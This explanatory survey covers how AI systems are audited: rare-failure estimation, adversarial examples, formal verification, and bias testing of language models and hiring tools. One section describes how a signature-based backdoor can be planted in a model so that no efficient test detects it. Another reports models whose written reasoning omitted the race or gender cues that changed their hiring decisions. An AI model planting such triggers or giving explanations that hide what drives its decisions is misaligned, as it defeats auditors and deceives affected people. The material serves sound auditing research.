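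Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and testers know nothing else about its failure rate, it has only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. Designers of airliner control systems aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone could support a claim that a system meets this target only after roughly a billion hours without such a failure, or more than 100,000 years. Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so a million tests may be affordable, but a billion carefully graded ones usually are not.

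### Conditions on the tests

These formulas require testers to draw inputs independently and in the same proportions as in actual use. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and has software reword each one 30,000 times. That makes 3 million tests, but if the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the tester has only 100 independent results. With no failures, the bound is 3% rather than one in a million.

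In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. For one distribution of hostile prompts, they report with 95% confidence that the model Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24% of the time. This figure applies only to that distribution and does not measure how often ordinary users would see such a leak. A different set of hostile prompts would give a different figure.

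When an AI agent works through a task in several stages, what testers can conclude from its failures also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The researchers calculate how many attempts at single stages the agent could then make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, because it no longer needs four successes in a row.

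Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the tests, whatever it has done before. The tests can't check this assumption. An agent that has reached the third stage on its own may have learned something that an agent placed there by testers has not.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most language models choose each token partly at random, so one safe answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their training. They first had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. They used a judge model to identify harmful answers.

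| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling this often is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They made an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often, by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. They then sampled from the copy and corrected for the change:

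estimated rate = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the copy gives it once in 5. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. These add up to about 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the original's rate of 0.0001. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

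The method requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities, and the copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has two kinds of harmful answer and the copy produces only one, the estimate will probably leave out the other. Each estimate also covers only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request innocuously could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

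### Making failures common, then extrapolating back

Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that developers have made rare through further training. In their main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords. The safe version always takes the same time, while an ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing. Their method, ALE, compares the model before and after the further training and works in three steps:

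1. Amplify. For every possible next token, they calculate how much the further training changed the logarithm of its probability. They then push the probabilities in the opposite direction, past the earlier model, until failures become common.
2. Locate. They try several strengths of amplification and measure how far the output moves from that of the earlier model. This needs no labels, and it helps them choose a strength just before the failure rate levels off.
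3. Estimate. They sample about 1,000 outputs at that strength and label each as a failure or not. The token probabilities of the failures show how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification, and the researchers use this to extrapolate back.

Suppose 12.5% of outputs fail at four steps of amplification above the earlier model, and each step multiplies the failure rate by 5. The earlier model's rate is 0.125 ÷ 5⁴, or 2 in 10,000. The further-trained model is one step lower, at 4 in 100,000. If the true factor were 6 instead of 5, the further-trained model's rate would be about 1.6 in 100,000, so a modest error in the factor would make the estimate about 2.5 times too high.

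Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs. ALE estimated rates as low as about 10⁻⁵ from about 1,000 labelled runs, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the count. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the count and another was five times too high. In one task, amplification produced none of the failing programs seen in the direct count. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate for that task, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high.

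ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line all the way back to the original model. It also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. So far, the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

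A one-in-a-billion probability can be written as the product of nine one-in-ten probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this idea to estimate how often random inputs make a model choose a particular token. They start with typical activations near the model's output and score each by how close it comes to making the model choose that token. They discard the lowest-scoring activations, replace them with copies of the rest, and change the copies slightly at random without letting them fall below the new minimum score. They repeat this until the activations make the model choose the token, then multiply the fractions kept in each round to get the estimate.

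They tested the method on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but only in small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. They got reference values by counting how often each event occurred in 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest events are uncertain.

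The method replaces the model's real activations with a distribution fitted to them. Some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong shape in its extremes, where rare events occur. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might. Methods that searched directly for suitable inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero.

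### A lower bound without sampling error

For a fixed prompt, an auditor can also prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at least a certain value. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The model gives a probability for each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that partial answer. A search follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When it reaches a harmful partial answer, it adds that answer's probability to a total and stops following the branch. Any harmful answers the search has missed would only add to this total, so the true probability is at least as high.

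These lower bounds require a definition of harm under which an answer that starts out harmful can't become harmless later. Most of the experiments used a short list of forbidden words, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would also count as harmful. A lower bound can prove that a model is capable of a failure, but not that failures are rare. The non-zero bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. In the case with the smallest bound, ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation gave an upper limit of 26%, so the true rate could have been anywhere between about 10⁻³⁴ and 26%.

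### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Any failure count depends on a grader, the person or program that decides which outputs are failures. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, and a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags the 10 real failures and about 10,000 good outputs, so about one flagged output in a thousand is a real failure.

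Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't help, even if the auditor knows the false flag rate is exactly 1%. The number of false flags would typically vary by about 100 from one sample of a million to the next, which is ten times the number of real failures. People could recheck the flagged outputs, but at two minutes each this would take about two months of full-time work. Adding another grader with the same error rate would reduce the false flags to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, but two language models may well make the same mistakes.

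Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers. With this grader, the estimate would be about 1%, a thousand times the true rate. Repeated sampling also makes small grading errors matter more. If the judge in the experiment by Angell and colleagues wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The ALE experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because software can check code by fixed rules or by running it, but no such check exists for whether medical advice is dangerous.

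### Why averages don't protect against attackers

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random. If only one 20-token prompt in 10³⁰ makes a model misbehave, random testing will almost certainly never find one. But 10⁷⁰ such prompts exist, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

Attackers can often find such inputs near ordinary ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, to make a network give the wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made a change to a photograph of a panda that was too small for people to notice. The network they tested labeled the original a panda with 58% confidence and the changed version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

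Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers, and raising any one of them by 0.01 moves the network's score by 0.00001, up for some numbers and down for others. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01, choosing each direction so that all the changes push the score the same way, the score moves by about 1.5. If a tester picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.004. The attacker moves the score nearly 400 times as far with changes of the same size. Someone with the network's parameters can calculate the right directions from the slopes that training uses. Others can estimate the directions from the network's outputs or try an attack that worked on a similar network.

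Auditors can also search for attacks, but finding none may only mean that the search was too weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences against adversarial examples. Seven worked mainly by making gradients misleading, which defeated the usual attacks. With better attacks, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

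### Proving a property for every input in a set

Formal verification can rule out failures on inputs that no one has tested. It proves that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the set might be all images that differ from a certain photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, and the condition might be that the classifier's answer stays the same. The proof doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't apply to other photographs.

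The toy network that scores loan applicants shows how this can work. Its first hidden unit computes income − debt and its second computes −income + 2 × debt − 1. Both replace negative results with zero. The score is 2 × first − 3 × second + 0.5. Suppose a lender wants to prove that everyone with an income between 4 and 5 and a debt between 1 and 2 gets a positive score. Bound propagation carries the limits through the network one layer at a time:

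1. Income minus debt is at least 4 − 2 = 2 and at most 5 − 1 = 4, so the first unit's activation is between 2 and 4.
2. The second unit's sum is at least −5 + 2 − 1 = −4 and at most −4 + 4 − 1 = −1. It is always negative, so the activation is 0.
3. The score is at least 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 and at most 2 × 4 + 0.5 = 8.5.

These few sums cover infinitely many applicants, but in larger networks the limits can become too wide to prove anything. Suppose one unit computes x + 1, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. Simple limits calculated from these ranges allow any output from 0 to 2, so they cannot prove that the output exceeds 0.4.

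Verifiers deal with this in two ways. They can split the inputs into smaller sets, which gives narrower limits. If x is split into the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the output's limits are 0.5 and 1.5 for each range, which is enough for the proof. They can also carry formulas forward instead of plain numbers, so that (x + 1) − x cancels to exactly 1.

### Why verification can take so long

Splitting can produce an enormous number of cases. A hidden unit that replaces negative sums with zero is either active or inactive, and if the limits don't determine which, the verifier may have to check both cases. With 100 undetermined units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

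Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of verification is NP-complete. A single input that violates a property quickly shows that the property is false, but no known method can always find such an input in a reasonable time. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each condition in the puzzle involves three true-or-false variables, and the solver must find values that satisfy all the conditions. A condition such as "A or B or C" becomes a hidden unit that computes 1 − A − B − C and replaces negative results with zero. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit gives 1 when all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. Other units detect values between 0 and 1. Checking whether any input satisfies every condition is then the same as solving the puzzle, and the network needs only one hidden layer.

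The result concerns the worst case, but verifiers can settle many practical questions quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on a wide range of tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which carries formulas forward and splits cases, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It and two other tools settled all 186 questions about a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

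The networks were small compared with current language models, ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The language model Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them, an older image classifier entered with 18 questions. The two transformers in one image-classification task had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and were about 60% accurate.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One such network, which classifies small photographs, got 83.5% of test images right. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

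Verifiers can also be faulty. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Computers also round numbers, so a proof based on exact arithmetic may not hold for a borderline input when the network runs on a real machine. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Properties with no formula

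A verifier needs a precise condition to check. The aircraft networks have five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write conditions using those numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer is safe", and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they do with it. Chaudhary and colleagues note that many of the properties people want from language models come from human ethics, which isn't inherently formal. They also argue that conventional verification methods lose too much precision on models that large and require parameters that companies don't release.

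Some parts of "unbiased" can be written as a formula. An auditor could use a verifier to try to prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score when all other inputs stay the same. A network that infers sex from other inputs could still pass. Comparing error rates requires repayment records, which aren't in the network.

A competition task called safeNLP shows how much researchers have to simplify a language problem before they can prove anything about it. Its developers wanted to check, among other things, that a classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. They used a language model to turn each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then drew a box around these lists. The task for verification programs is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only that network,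 which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers. It may also fail to cover rewordings that the developers didn't think of, because these can fall outside the box.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

If a common assumption in cryptography is true, no practical test can detect certain backdoors. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden way to make a system misbehave on demand, such as the trigger phrases that researchers planted by poisoning training data.

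The construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A dishonest developer can add a signature check to a classifier. The check treats tiny details of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest version. Someone with the secret key can slightly change almost any input, such as a loan application, to get the result they want.

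The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that no efficient method can forge one. With black-box access, finding an input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature. No efficient black-box test can therefore tell the versions apart, even if the auditor chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs. For the same reason, no verifier can efficiently produce a counterexample. The rule of three still holds, since the failure rate on random inputs is close to zero.

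An auditor who can inspect the parameters might notice the signature check. The researchers therefore designed a second kind of backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The developer plants it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The researchers proved that it stays hidden for one simple training method, assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve, but they did not prove this for large language models. Neither result shows that any system in use contains such a backdoor.

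In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. So far, their guarantees apply only when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns.

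## Why do bias audits of the same model disagree?

Two auditors can study the same decisions, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether a network is biased, because they compared different rates. Say a lender's network flags borrowers who are likely to default, and the lender later learns who did. An auditor who also knows which of two groups, A and B, each borrower belongs to can check for at least three kinds of equality:

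- Demographic parity means that the network flags the same share of each group: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
- Equal error rates means that it wrongly flags the same share of those who repay, P(flagged | repaid, A) = P(flagged | repaid, B), and misses the same share of those who default, P(not flagged | defaulted, A) = P(not flagged | defaulted, B).
- Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups: P(defaulted | flagged, A) = P(defaulted | flagged, B).

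A network usually can't meet all three demands, though each sounds reasonable. In the table, half of group A and a fifth of group B default. Networks X and Y both miss 20% of the defaulters in each group.

| | X, group A | X, group B | Y, group A | Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
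| Repayers flagged | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% | 45% | 24% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Network X's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but people who would repay are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Network Y is equally likely to flag repayers in either group, but its flags are wrong a third of the time for group B and a ninth of the time for group A. Neither network flags the same share of each group. A network that flagged 35% of each group would flag 350 people in group B, where only 200 default, so at least 150 of those flags would be wrong.

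The conflict follows from an identity that Chouldechova (2017) set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that defaults, let PPV be the predictive value, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Correctly flagged borrowers make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones, and dividing these by the share who repay, 1 − p, gives

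FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ, unless every flag is right. With a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, a base rate of 50% gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and a base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The lender could lower group A's false-positive rate from 20% to 5% without changing the predictive value, but only by missing 80% of the group's defaulters.

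### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

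Chouldechova examined the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found equal predictive value but unequal error rates. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the score could not have both equal predictive value and equal error rates. If predictive value and miss rates had both been equal, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Raising the cutoff for "high risk", as some critics of ProPublica suggested, did not remove the imbalance.

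The identity makes some difference between groups unavoidable, but that doesn't make the disparity acceptable, because its size depends on how good the predictions are. If the lender's network had a predictive value of 95% instead of 80%, with the same miss rate, the false-positive rates would be about 4% and 1%, a gap of 3 points instead of 15. A developer who could have collected better data is therefore partly responsible for the gap. The base rates are also open to question, since records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest.

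Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates can affect defendants. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence and the false-positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more in the first group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while error rates relate more closely to how the system treats people, which is what fairness is about. But Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ even when a judge applies the same standard to everyone, and that forcing them to be equal can harm the people it is meant to protect. An auditor can calculate all these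 rates, but somebody else has to decide which of them matters for a given use.

### Too few people in too many groups

Even auditors who agree on a definition may disagree because their samples are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

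people in each group. For a five-point difference near 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,570. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number. Only the relevant people count, too. If 5% of borrowers default, comparing miss rates near 50% takes 1,570 defaulters per group, and so about 31,400 borrowers in each.

An audit that checks only a few large groups can miss bias against combinations of them. A network that approves only young men and old women may approve men and women at the same rate, and young and old people at the same rate, while refusing every young woman. To rule this out, the auditor has to check the combined groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these. Checking them all would require 1.6 million people even if people were spread evenly across the groups, and in real data some groups contain almost nobody. Testing each group separately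 would also raise about 51 false alarms on a perfectly fair network, and a threshold strict enough to prevent these would roughly triple the number of people needed.

If a group can also ignore some attributes, as "women over 60" does, ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups. With more attributes, checking every group soon becomes impossible. Michael Kearns and colleagues proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem: finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing on data that no rule fits perfectly. Researchers know of no efficient method that always solves that problem, even for simple kinds of rule, so there is probably no shortcut that works in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms may still find a mistreated group, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

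### When nobody recorded race or sex

Many organisations don't have the group data that these calculations need. American lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses, using census figures on the racial makeup of each surname and area.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Take two groups of equal size with approval rates of 60% and 40%, and a method that guesses the group correctly 80% of the time. The people it assigns to the higher group will have an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and the others 44%, so a gap of 20 points looks like one of 12. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, but only if the errors are unrelated to the decisions, and often they are related. For example,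 if a method relies on addresses, the Black applicants it identifies will mostly be those who live in predominantly Black areas. If the lender refuses people from those areas more often, the estimated gap may be too large. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that such estimates can err in either direction.

### How bias tests for language models work

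Auditors of a lender's network know what to count because the network makes one kind of decision. A language model can write almost anything, so researchers have to choose a task to test first, and their choices differ widely.

Some tests measure associations. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks whether the lists of numbers that represent words for women are closer to those for words about family than to those for words about careers. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and counts how often a model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. Other tests have a model complete phrases such as "The nurse is a". BBQ tests something closer to a decision by having a model answer questions about short scenes. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes its two levels. At one level, the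 scene doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. At the other, the scene contains the answer, and BBQ tests whether a stereotype overrides it.

Audits that simulate decisions use a method from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with either Black-sounding or white-sounding names and counted the callbacks. Researchers now give language models pairs of résumés like these.

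Association tests such as WEAT are easy to run, but they often don't predict bias in a model's decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with differences in error rates and predictive value on several tasks, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of test material. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour when researchers took both measurements on the same dataset. On a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) instead matched WEAT's words to those in the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed close to zero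 for detecting hate speech.

Those studies mostly used models that are now old and small. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the models had to guess the standing of a person's school or university from a surname alone, seven clearly rated elite surnames above common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated them 62 points higher on a 100-point scale. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the names changed. For five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less precise but showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

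Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this figure is weak evidence. Gemini's result is more informative because its association was very strong but had almost no effect on its decisions. However, Abdullah X's candidates came with clear evidence of merit, and a surname might affect a model's decisions more when there is less information about the candidate.

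Tests that look more alike don't agree closely either. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias, scores a model's answers to the same prompts with and without written reasoning first. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.61, and the direct answers alone give a misleading ranking of methods for reducing bias. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used evaluation methods rank the same models differently.

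### One model, opposite results

One large study of hiring found that GPT-4o-mini favours women, and another found that it favours men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested the model on pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements, asking for a yes or no to a phone interview. The applicants in each of the 48,048 pairs differed only in name and gender. The model gave both the same answer about 96% of the time, but when the answers differed it more often said yes to the woman, so the overall yes rate was 1.85 percentage points higher for women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had the same model estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 a year higher for the male versions.

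The studies asked for different outputs and changed different things on the résumé. Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns, and also the descriptions, so that a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". They then separated the two kinds of change on 300 résumés. The table shows how much higher the models' estimates were for each male version when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

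| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (may be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

With the descriptions held constant, GPT-4o-mini no longer showed a clear preference for men, so most of the contradiction disappears. Whether the effect of the descriptions counts as bias is debatable. People do describe men and women differently, and a model that bases pay on those differences will produce different pay for men and women. But a technical lead may earn more than a people manager for reasons unrelated to gender.

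The wording doesn't explain everything, because for the other three models a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate. When the prompt described the model as a senior expert with fairness training, only Llama still showed a clear effect. In the recommendations that the models wrote for the same candidates, the adjectives depended mostly on the descriptions and hardly ever on the name. An auditor who looked only at salaries would therefore have reached a different conclusion about the same model than one who looked only at recommendations.

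Results also go out of date. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial or gender gap. The researchers suggest that changes in later training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause.

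### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models simple hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate. Like earlier researchers, they found almost no difference by race or gender. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11, even though the prompt still contained the same instructions against bias.

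The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. With Meta's company description and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps. Telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. That test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

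The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. With white-box access to open models, they found directions in the activations that correspond to race and gender, and moved every activation to a neutral midpoint along them. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would remain on the résumé if names were deleted.

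The prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and adding them could change the results again. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that models favour women in many studies, but that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the advertisement.

Smaller changes to a test can also affect its result. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose "he" or "she" for someone in a sentence, such as a mechanic who tells a customer that the repair is finished. Given only that sentence, four of the models partly followed common stereotypes about the role. The researchers then added a sentence before it that referred to the customer as "he" or "she", which gave no information about the mechanic's gender. The link with stereotypes mostly disappeared, and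 in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's.

In 19–52% of the cases, depending on the model, a constant push in one direction could not explain how the extra sentence changed the answer, so an auditor could not correct for the change by subtracting a fixed amount. The models were small and had to pick one of two pronouns. Nobody has yet run the test on people, who might be swayed as well.

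*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt set the scene in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the stated audience moved some models' scores by 13 points and left others almost unchanged.

Rewording an audit's questions can change models' bias scores without changing their ranking much. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put the same questions to eight models in five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points. Part of that variation was random, since asking three times in identical words changed 6.3% of the answers, compared with about 10.5% for three different wordings. The order of the models stayed mostly the same, apart from some swaps in the middle. Auditors can therefore be more confident about which of several models is the least biased on one test than about how biased a model will be at a particular company.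 The best available test of bias at a company uses that company's own prompt, job advertisements and résumés.

### What New York City's hiring audits measured

New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

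impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

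The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so it can't show whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. It is also uncertain when few people apply. With 100 men and 100 women, a measured ratio of 0.8 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences between groups elsewhere in the score range. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the shares are equal. But if men have all ten of the highest scores, an employer who interviews the top ten will interview only men.

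Missing data can reverse an audit's result. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If those 50 applicants were all women, it would be 0.73, and if they were all men, men would be the less selected group, with a ratio of 0.89. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published under the law. Most did not report ratios that suggested a breach of the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers accounted for applicants whose race or sex was missing, they found that the tools could often have been in breach.

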